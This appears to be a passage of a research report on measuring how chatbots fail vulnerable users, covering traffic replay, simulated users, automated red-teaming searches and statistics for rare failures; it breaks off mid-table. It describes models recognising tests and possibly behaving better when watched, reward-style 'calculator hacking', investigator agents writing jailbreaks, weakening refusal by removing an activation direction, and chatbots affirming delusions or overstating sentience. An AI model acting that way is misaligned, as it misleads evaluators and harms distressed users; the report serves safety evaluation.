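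### Why real conversations help

Replaying real conversations can test situations that nobody thought of in advance. A large enough sample will include messages in Hausa, messages full of typos and odd questions about table salt, in the proportions in which people send them. It will also include long conversation histories, which take a lot of work to write by hand. Because the sample is drawn by message, someone who sends 10,000 messages a month is 1,000 times as likely to appear as someone who sends ten. This is useful here because several of the lawsuits concern very heavy users.

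Models also rarely recognise the replay as a test, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it does with real users. When given complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For six sets of conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%. References to how somebody might grade or monitor the model appeared in its reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones and up to 76% of conventional tests.

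Those six sets were coding tasks, exam questions and scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or deceive, and many are easy to recognise as tests from their format. None included conversations with a person in distress, so the study doesn't show how much harder a replay is to recognise as a test than a well-written test conversation of that kind.

Newer models may also be more likely to notice that a replay is a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The gap is hard to interpret, because the original traffic came from several models and a language model had to imitate the tools that Astra used. OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which a judge tried to pick the real conversation from a pair. It chose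 the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Replays of ordinary chats need fewer imitation tools and may well be more convincing. Still, the close match for GPT-5.2 may not hold for its successors.

### Why the rarest situations escape

OpenAI states that the method, as tested, can't measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would still happen almost 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest measuring rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

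The problem is worse for a rare context than for a rare output. Suppose one message in 50,000 comes from a person deep in a shared delusion with the chatbot. A sample of 200,000 would contain about four such messages. If the old model fails on one of the four and the new model fails on two, the failure rate in this group may have doubled, but a difference of one failure could easily be chance.

Finding a new kind of failure takes even more occurrences. The researchers assumed that their search program would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. A failure is nearly certain to appear that often only if it occurs about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, or 2.9 times per 100,000. GPT-5.4's rate for unsafe help with self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so a new failure slightly rarer than that could have gone unnoticed.

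There is little evidence about how well the search works. OpenAI knows of only one significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period, the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so it is weak evidence that the search can find rare failures. The search also looked only for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user or cheating on a task, so a new way of giving bad advice to a sick person might not count.

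The simulation also stops after one reply, so the user never reacts to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. That result is for overall accuracy, so it may not hold for delusions and dependence, which probably rely on a slow build-up of agreement, unlike most of the 20 kinds of failure.

As in DelusionEval, every replayed history also comes from a different model. The forecast will be too high if the new model is better at steering people away from a delusion, and too low if it is worse, because the conversations it would have led into trouble are missing. This could be one reason the forecast for dependence was so far off, but Williams and colleagues did not test that explanation.

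OpenAI's study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and all traffic from other companies' products. Someone ashamed of what they are about to write may well choose a Temporary Chat. The study also leaves out patients who upload lab reports and users of companion or counselling apps that other companies have built on OpenAI models. It covered only Thinking models, while ChatGPT's free default is an Instant model.

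Finally, past traffic can't contain uses that don't exist yet. Conversations from before OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to US users in July 2026, for example, could show only part of how people would use it. World events and the time of year also change what people write. In the study, failure rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers concluded that sampling only the most recent conversations may be better.

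### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't run this test on OpenAI's traffic because the conversations are private. The researchers therefore tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their anonymised chats.

The researchers had three newer models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's private reasoning also helps a grader detect deception, but outsiders can't read it. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error on deception-type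 failures from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a rare one. The errors were much larger for failures involving agents, which hardly existed when people wrote the replayed conversations.

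WildChat is a poor source for the situations in this report. About 67% of the sampled conversations have two user messages or fewer, and 3% consist of a single greeting. People who knew their chats would become public probably wrote less about suicide or delusions. Even if they had written about these subjects as often as other users do, 100,000 replies would contain about four cases of unsafe help with self-harm at GPT-5.4's observed rate.

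A public collection lets anyone compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated test conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising, because Petri is meant to draw out serious misbehaviour and most WildChat conversations are brief and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll think both tests may mostly measure common faults, such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals. If so, a good rank on either test would be weak evidence of how a model treats someone in crisis. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using a second judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge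 was also an OpenAI model.

### Continuing conversations that had already gone wrong

Anthropic has new models continue real conversations from partway through. It uses chats that users shared through a feedback button and in which they expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies, some of which were poor. The new model receives those replies as its own, so the test measures whether it can change course.

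Anthropic ran two other tests on suicide and self-harm, one with single messages it had generated and one with longer conversations. The table gives the share of appropriate responses. For single messages, it covers only those that showed clear risk.

| Model | Single message | Longer conversation | Continuing a real conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
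| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

On single messages the oldest model did almost as well as the newest, but in the continuation test the gap between them was 55 percentage points. A developer who tested only single messages would have missed that gap. Anthropic ran all three tests without Claude's usual system prompt, and Claude's website also shows a banner with helplines when a classifier detects a risk, so real users had more protection than the test results reflect. The models tested are from the 4.5 generation or older, and Anthropic has since released several newer ones.

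Results for sycophancy were much worse. When the models continued a broad set of older conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not limit the set to conversations in which the older model had replied badly, so some may have needed little correction, and the 10% is hard to interpret. The company accepts that all three models have a lot of room for improvement. It attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushing back. Users sometimes found the pushback excessive, and Anthropic says it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

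These percentages are not failure rates for real use. To a first approximation, the share of all the new model's replies that fail in this way is d · (1 − c), where d is the share of its replies that come in conversations that have already gone wrong, and c is the share of those replies that correct course. Anthropic's test measures c but can't measure d, because Anthropic chose the conversations by subject, they came only from people who pressed the feedback button, and an older model wrote the earlier replies.

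An invented example shows the effect of d, the share of replies that fall in conversations that have gone wrong. If one model corrects course in 91% of those replies and its d is 1 in 1,000, it fails nine times per 100,000 replies. If a second model corrects course only 36% of the time but its d is 1 in 100,000, it fails about 0.6 times per 100,000 replies. The second model would do far worse on Anthropic's test but much less harm overall, although the few people who did end up in such a conversation would be worse off than with the first model.

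Every conversation in the continuation test concerns the situation of interest, so a few hundred can reveal a difference in c that a uniform sample of a million messages might miss. To turn the test's 91% into a rate, Anthropic would have to measure how often its new models get into such conversations. Replaying its own traffic could provide a first estimate, but with only one new reply per conversation, it would mostly count conversations that had gone wrong because of an older model's replies.

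## Can simulated users and automated search find situations that past traffic lacks?

Replaying old conversations can't test situations that nobody has recorded. Researchers have tried to create such situations by having a person play a vulnerable user, having a language model play the user, or having a program search for messages that draw out a particular bad reply. With all of these methods, it is uncertain whether a real person would ever have written the messages.

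### A researcher plays the user

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, built their test around one invented man, Lee, who was depressed, withdrawn and felt detached from reality. A psychology researcher played Lee in ChatGPT in September 2025, drawing on published case reports and advice from psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. The researcher planned the themes but adapted each message to GPT-5's last reply. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that the world was a computer simulation he could edit. The chatbot took the name Anima, said it was becoming conscious and helped him log evidence.

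The team then gave this transcript to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side, and added a test message. In some of the 16 test messages, Lee wanted to stop his medication, hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist or cut off his family. Each model answered 12 of the messages with no history, after the first 50 turns and after all 116, and the other four only after all 116. People with psychology training scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. They didn't know which model had written which reply, and their scores agreed well.

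| Model | Average risk (0–3) | Average safety (0–3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant (OpenAI) | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more protective. The two safer models often took responsibility for the earlier replies, so that changing course would not feel like a betrayal. A test with a single message would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and understated how protective the other two were.

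Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, another model that does well on short tests, got worse when given more history from real people. Lee's delusion escalates steadily over 116 turns, which may be an easier warning sign to recognise than anything in a long, rambling real conversation.

The study has one patient, one history and, for nearly every test, one reply per model. To check whether single replies were representative, the team sampled five more replies in each of two cases. Claude took the same position each time. Grok affirmed Lee's veiled suicidal thoughts in four replies and hedged in the fifth.

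*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the earlier study for testing few models and controlling its script loosely. The loose script matters little for comparing the models, because they all received the same finished transcript, but it makes the study hard to repeat with a new patient. The 2026 paper also objects that the AI in the earlier study was not part of the delusion, which is hard to reconcile with Anima.

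The method's main drawback is the labour it takes. A researcher had to stay in role for a whole conversation to produce one history, and a developer would want hundreds of histories for each new model.

### A language model plays the user

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe an automated test of how chatbots treat users who may be suicidal. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed it, and it works as follows:

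1. Clinicians write profiles of users, covering their background, symptoms, level of suicide risk and how openly they talk about it.
2. A language model plays each user in a conversation with the chatbot under test.
3. A second model, the judge, checks whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, pointed to human help, stayed supportive and kept within the limits of an AI. On each of these points, the worst thing the chatbot did decides the rating.
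4. The ratings for all conversations produce an overall result for the chatbot.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested the judge's reliability in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* by simulating 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using ten profiles. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority rating. This is a large improvement on the first version, in which the judge matched clinicians on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the question (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025).

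Overall agreement was high, but the four models that the researchers tried as judges caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians had marked as potentially very harmful. The clinicians worked for Spring Health, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. If the judge is roughly right, the chatbots failed in half of the 90 conversations to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger.

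The simulated users were less convincing than the judge. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication 2.89 out of 5 on average and complained most about repetition. Each profile specified low, moderate or high openness about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' impression matched the instruction in only 36.5% of ratings, compared with about 33% for guessing if the three levels were equally common. This is a serious problem because users who only hint at their thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, and the test can't be relied on to include them.

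In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more lifelike by giving them a simple psychology. They started with 516 published psychotherapy cases, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096 patient profiles. A model called the Observer turns each profile into a network of events, thoughts, feelings, behaviours and bodily sensations, with arrows showing which ones trigger or reinforce others. For a woman traumatised by a car accident, one arrow might run from the accident to fear, and another from fear to avoiding travel.

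A second model, the Actor, receives the network and talks as that patient. Between 1% and 16% of the arrows start out hidden, so the patient doesn't mention those connections until something in the conversation brings them up. During training, the Observer reads the Actor's conversations and tries to reconstruct the network. A closer reconstruction gives a higher reward.

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed SimAI and three older simulators for 15 minutes. SimAI received the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. For staying in role it scored 3.87, while the best of the older simulators scored 4.47, perhaps because SimAI's patients vary more. These interviews resembled therapy sessions, so they are weak evidence of how a lonely person writes to a chatbot over several weeks. The researchers also acknowledge that the reward measures only whether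 a conversation fits its network, and real patients' minds may not work like the networks.

They then had 42 simulated users hold long conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and scored the replies with the scheme that Nicholls and colleagues had used. Claude was the safest and GPT-4o the riskiest. Nicholls and colleagues also found Claude much safer than the other two, but no significant difference between GPT-4o and Gemini. The agreement is encouraging, but this was not a difficult test, because there were only three models and one was far safer than the others.

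Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran the largest of these simulations. It produced over 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most still helped too readily with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. The Habib family alleges a similar failure, in which ChatGPT helped schedule a post for after their son's death.

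### A program searches for the message

Even 50,000 conversations cover only the kinds of user that somebody thought to describe. A search program can instead start from a bad reply and look for messages that produce it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*.

The investigator receives a description of the unwanted behaviour and writes a message to the model under test, which replies. Training makes the investigator more likely to write the kind of message that produced the behaviour. A further training step rewards it for new strategies, because otherwise it might keep repeating one that works.

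The researchers compare this to Bayesian inference, which reasons backwards from a result to its probable causes. For a bad reply y, the ideal investigator would write message x with a probability proportional to

π(x) · p(y | x)

where π(x) is how likely a person is to write x, and p(y | x) is how likely the model is to answer x with y. The factor π(x) keeps the search realistic. Nobody knows it exactly, so in practice a language model has to estimate how natural a message looks.

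Raising π(x) to a power λ between 0 and 1 loosens this constraint, and lowering λ moves the search from the realistic worst case towards the unrestricted one. Suppose message A produces the bad reply 90% of the time and message B only 2% of the time, but people are a million times as likely to write B. At λ = 1, B scores about 22,000 times as high as A. Once λ falls below about 0.28, A scores higher, and at λ = 0 realism has no effect on the score.

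Requiring a search to use natural wording isn't enough, because a jailbreak can be written in good English. The investigator models of Li, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote readable messages that succeeded on every harmful request in a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection for testing attacks. They also got the model to invent facts 85% of the time. The jailbreaks concern attackers, but the invented facts could matter to benign users, though only if those users would plausibly write such messages, which a person has to judge.

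Rare failures are also hard to search for, as Transluce's chief scientist Sarah Schwettmann describes in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Suppose a message leads to the bad reply once in 10,000 samples. If the program samples 100 replies, it will see no failure 99% of the time. With a message that is ten times as effective, it will still see none 90% of the time, so it usually can't tell that it is getting closer.

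Transluce's answer is to draw bad replies from a separate helper model, and then calculate how likely the tested model would have been to write them. A standard inequality then gives a lower bound on the failure probability f(x):

log f(x) ≥ E[log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

Here the helper writes only bad replies y, each with probability q(y | x), and E is the average over those replies. The bound rises as the message improves, even when the program has found no failures in the tested model. In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce says it used this method to train agents that write realistic prompts for open models such as Llama and Qwen. The calculation needs the tested model's own probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models.

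The bound applies to one message at a time. It can show that a model fails on a message at least once in 10,000 attempts, but not whether anybody sends that message. Transluce has since published *WeirdChat* (2026), a catalogue of over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour that its automated methods drew out of open models. The patterns range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm.

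### Petri and other automated auditors

Anthropic's Petri uses a language model as an auditor, without needing to train an investigator. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. The auditor then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools and adapts to what the tested model does. A judge model scores the transcript. Bloom, a related tool, generates its own scenarios for a given behaviour. Anthropic says each Bloom conversation runs until the auditor reaches a turn limit or elicits the behaviour.

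Scores from such tools aren't failure rates. When Anthropic ran an automated audit of OpenAI's models, it warned that the averages depended heavily on which situations its fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts covered. As with SecLens, repeating a search until it succeeds also inflates the scores.

*BLOOM-WILT* argues that automated auditors such as Bloom are inefficient at finding rare behaviour because they don't optimise for it, and proposes an addition that does. Anthropic, by contrast, objects to methods that optimise individual prompts, because they tend to produce very specific attacks that are unlikely to turn up in real use. Both criticisms can be right, since a stronger search finds rarer failures but also has more chances to exploit any weakness in the realism constraint.

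Anthropic's alternative is to search for whole categories of message, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. A category counts only if many different messages in it get a bad reply, so a success is unlikely to depend on one odd wording. But the search can miss a dangerous question in a broad category. Hardly any questions about substituting ingredients would get a harmful answer, so the search might well miss the one about replacing chloride.

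### Simulated patients and real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the best available check on simulated users. In the randomised trial, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, decided how urgently the patient needed care and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Some participants had to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that can draw on search results. The control group could use whatever they liked, and most searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

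The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table shows how the models did on their own and the share of conversations with participants in which the models mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right level of care | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
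| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The models nearly always named a relevant condition when they received the full scenario, but fewer than 34.5% of participants using a chatbot did. Fewer than 44.2% of these participants chose the right level of care. The control group, which had a search engine, named relevant conditions more often and chose the right level of care about equally often.

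Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of the 16 added to it later. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants also failed to pick out the models' good suggestions. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants listed at the end.

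Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The simulated users got better results than the real ones, and their results varied less. The two sets of results were only weakly correlated, so the simulations could not reliably show which combinations of model and scenario would go badly. A likely reason is that a language model given a full description of a patient passes on most of it clearly and follows the advice it gets, while many of the real participants did neither.

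The trial is also limited because its participants were pretending to be ill, its three models are now old, and its simulation used earlier techniques than SimAI's. A newer simulator might predict people's behavior better, but its developers would have to show this with a similar comparison. High ratings from professionals would not be enough to show it, because a simulated patient can seem realistic in an interview and still explain symptoms far better than most people do.

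### Length, mood and persistence

No comparable trial exists for people in crisis, but simulated users seem to differ from them in how long their conversations run and how they write. Nicholls and colleagues note that earlier simulations usually ran for 8 to 20 turns, while reported cases of delusion often involve hundreds or thousands of exchanges. The generated messages in the triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues were unusually long and complete. By contrast, one of the professionals who tested SimAI praised its severely depressed patient for answers as short as "Numb" and "Not sure".

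Mood is also hard to imitate. Aquilina and colleagues made their simulated people more distressed on a fixed schedule, so a good reply from the chatbot couldn't calm them and a bad one couldn't bring on the crisis early. The researchers acknowledge that real distress can rise and fall over short periods. Two clinically trained raters checked whether the messages showed what the instructions had asked for. Agreement was high for the level of distress (κ = 0.81) but only moderate for the presence of a delusion (κ = 0.57).

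Some simulated users also push harder than most real people would. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines types of vulnerability, such as depression, with aims, such as having a belief confirmed, which is a systematic way to cover situations that past traffic lacks. But in one scenario the simulated user has to press the chatbot for agreement while hiding that this is the goal. Real people seek agreement too, often without noticing, but a simulated user that seeks it in every message starts to resemble an attacker.

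Real users may stay longer because of what the chatbot says. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people who had been through such spirals and found that every participant's chatbot had claimed to love them or be their close friend, and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations that included behavior like this were about twice as long as those that didn't. This is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted the declarations. But a simulation that always stops after 16 turns can't detect any effect on conversation length.

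### What each method can show

| Method | Does the failure exist? | How bad is it? | How often does it occur? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person plays the user | Yes, in the cases played | Experts can judge the replies | No |
| A model plays the user | Yes, if experts find the conversation plausible | Partly, since the user's reactions are simulated | Only for the chosen profiles, and only if the users are realistic |
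| Automated search | Yes, including failures nobody had predicted | Only as well as the judge can tell | No, though it can bound the failure rate for one message |
| Trial with real people | Yes, if the failure is common | Yes, because it measures what people decide | For the tested situations |

One transcript is enough to show that a failure exists, if there is a convincing argument that a benign user could have written the user's messages. Automated search is the most useful method for this because it can reach situations that nobody planned for. But it can't show that a situation is safe, since a stronger search might have found a failure.

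A trial is the best way to measure the effect on people, but it is poor at finding rare failures. Bean's study had 600 conversations per model, so a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations had only a 45% chance of appearing. Researchers also could not ethically assign people in a suicidal crisis to a chatbot that might encourage them. For the worst harms, developers will have to depend on role-play, simulation and the records of people who have already come to harm.

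Simulated users could in principle also help to estimate how often failures occur, if the developer knew what share of real traffic comes from the group they represent. The estimate would be wrong to the extent that simulated users behave differently from real ones, and the direction of the error isn't known. In Bean's trial, simulated users made the chatbots look better than they were, so a developer relying on them would have expected too few failures. Simulated users who press for agreement in every message could easily produce too many failures.

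## Can a failure too rare to see in testing still be estimated?

Suppose a developer tests a model on n messages and sees no failures. If the model fails on each message with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, is common in medicine, where a treatment may have caused no complications so far only because few patients have had it. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

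Suppose the developer replays a million ordinary messages and finds no unsafe help with self-harm. The rule then gives an upper limit of 3 in a million on the failure rate. But if 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated, only about 500 of the million do, and nearly all the danger is in those. With 500 clean replies, the failure rate among them could still be as high as 0.6%, or one in 167. That limit is 2,000 times as high as the first, though both come from the same test.

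If a model has no failures in 50 test conversations with people in crisis, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995 tests without a failure, according to the exact formula in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026).

These figures assume that the tests are independent, which may not be true of test items that share an author or derive from the same prompt. If the 50 conversations are variations on five scripts, and the model behaves the same way in every variation of a script, the developer has in effect run five tests, and the limit is 45%. In a replay, the 500 crisis messages could come from a few dozen heavy users. The developer also has to fix the number of tests beforehand, because testing until the result looks good requires a different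 formula.

Checking many groups takes more tests as well. Each 95% limit may be wrong 5% of the time, so about one in 20 could be wrong. One remedy is to divide the allowed 5% among the limits, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes for several kinds of critical error. With 20 groups, each gets 0.25%, and the limit after n tests with no failures rises to about 6/n.

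The 95% confidence level is only a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the required confidence from the stakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing. A clean run then justifies release only if an unsafe model had at most a 1% chance of producing it. By the formula above, this takes about 460 clean tests if "unsafe" means failing once in 100 messages, and about 46,000 if it means once in 10,000.

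### Testing the rare group more heavily

The most direct way to learn more about people in crisis is to test more of their messages. In stratified sampling, a developer divides the traffic into groups, tests each group as heavily as necessary, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic:

A = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here w is a group's share of messages, f is its failure rate and A is the average failure rate.

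In an invented example, 0.05% of the messages sent to a model show signs of suicidal thoughts. A developer collects 50,000 of them, about as many as a uniform sample of 100 million messages would contain. The model fails on 1,000, or 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.12 percentage points. A uniform sample of a million messages would have contained about 500 such messages and ten failures, with a margin of 1.2 points. Failures in this group add 0.0005 × 0.02, or one bad reply per 100,000 messages, to the overall failure rate.

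Messages from outside the crisis group still need testing. If the developer tests 50,000 of them and finds no failures, then by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as six per 100,000, which is six times what the crisis group adds. Some of these messages also come from people in danger whom the company's detector missed.

The share is uncertain, so the table shows what happens in a service with a billion messages a day if the share is three times too high or too low.

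| True share of crisis messages | Failure rate in the group | Bad replies per 100,000 messages | Bad replies per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.017% | 2% | 0.33 | 3,300 |
| 0.05% | 2% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.15% | 2% | 3 | 30,000 |

The group's own failure rate doesn't depend on the share, and neither does a comparison of two models on the same crisis messages.

An error in the estimated share of crisis messages matters less if the same detector also picks the test messages. Suppose the detector flags 0.15% of messages, but two-thirds of those are false alarms from people in no danger, whom the model answers well. If the model fails in 2% of genuine crises, it fails on about 0.67% of flagged messages, and 0.15% × 0.67% still gives the correct total of one failure per 100,000 messages. But if the share comes from the detector and the test conversations come from clinicians who wrote only genuine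 crises, the calculation becomes 0.15% × 2%, which is three times too high.

### Making a rare reply common

Stratified sampling helps with rare contexts, but it doesn't help much with a message that the model answers badly only once in 10,000 times, because even 500 sampled replies to that message will usually all be good.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many failures such small samples miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

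Some of that rise could come from mistakes by the grader, which is also a language model. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 on average, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe replies.

Sampling 10,000 replies to every message is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which draws replies from a model that fails often and then corrects for the difference:

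1. They make an unsafe copy of the model. They compare its internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the average difference gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the copy refuse less often.
2. They keep the copy close to the original, for example by letting it write only the first few words of a reply before the original takes over. They choose the settings on a small part of the test set.
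3. They sample replies from the copy, and the grader marks the harmful ones.
4. They multiply each harmful reply by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the original would write reply y and q(y) is the probability that the copy would. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of replies sampled, estimates the original's failure probability.

Suppose the copy writes harmful replies 10% of the time, and each one is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. In 500 samples the developer sees about 50 harmful replies, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

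In the experiments, estimates from 1,000 samples of the unsafe copy mostly matched those from 10,000 samples of the original. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They could only check estimates for requests where the original had failed at least once in 10,000 tries. They also report far smaller probabilities, down to a few in a trillion, which are too small to confirm by ordinary sampling.

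Most of the tests used harmful requests, but one set is closer to the subject of this report. It had 20 leading questions meant to elicit sycophancy, such as whether the model agreed that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated, and 20 meant to elicit invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. The method can therefore work without an attacker's request. However, agreeing about work schedules is harmless, and the researchers chose leading questions because a typical harmless message almost never gets a bad reply.

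A precise estimate for one message may not apply to someone who asks the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to attack the model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully in the original wording and a 19% chance in the worst rewording. If replies to people in distress are this sensitive to wording, developers have to test many wordings of the same message, not just sample more replies to one wording.

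Importance sampling needs the model's weights, which outsiders usually lack. The experiments covered only single messages and models that don't reason before answering. To estimate failures in a conversation, the developer would need a simulated user to write the later messages, and simulated users may not behave like real ones.

An importance-sampling estimate can also be far too low. If the original model fails in two ways and the copy shows only one of them, the samples will almost never include the other. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how this can happen even when the copy fails often. For example, a copy that has stopped refusing might readily write dangerous instructions but seldom agree with a delusion, and a developer who relied on it would underestimate how often the original agrees with delusions.

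Searching over messages has the same weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that such searches often find no message that triggers the rarest failures, so the estimate is zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without the unsafe copy, and keep shifting their sampling to half-written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. They judge this from the model's internal representations, so their method also needs the weights.

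### Extending the trend to more messages

An estimate for each message in a test set doesn't cover messages outside the set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to predict how bad the worst message in a much larger set would be.

The researchers start with the elicitation probability p of each test message, the chance that one sampled reply to it is bad. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p) with natural logarithms, to spread out the probabilities that bunch up near zero. S is the share of messages that score above a given value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that among the highest scores, log S will often fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

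In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 1,000 messages. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the worst has a probability of 1%. For simplicity, the line passes through only those two points. Each tenfold increase in the number of messages then adds about 0.41 to the highest score.

| Number of messages | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
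| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
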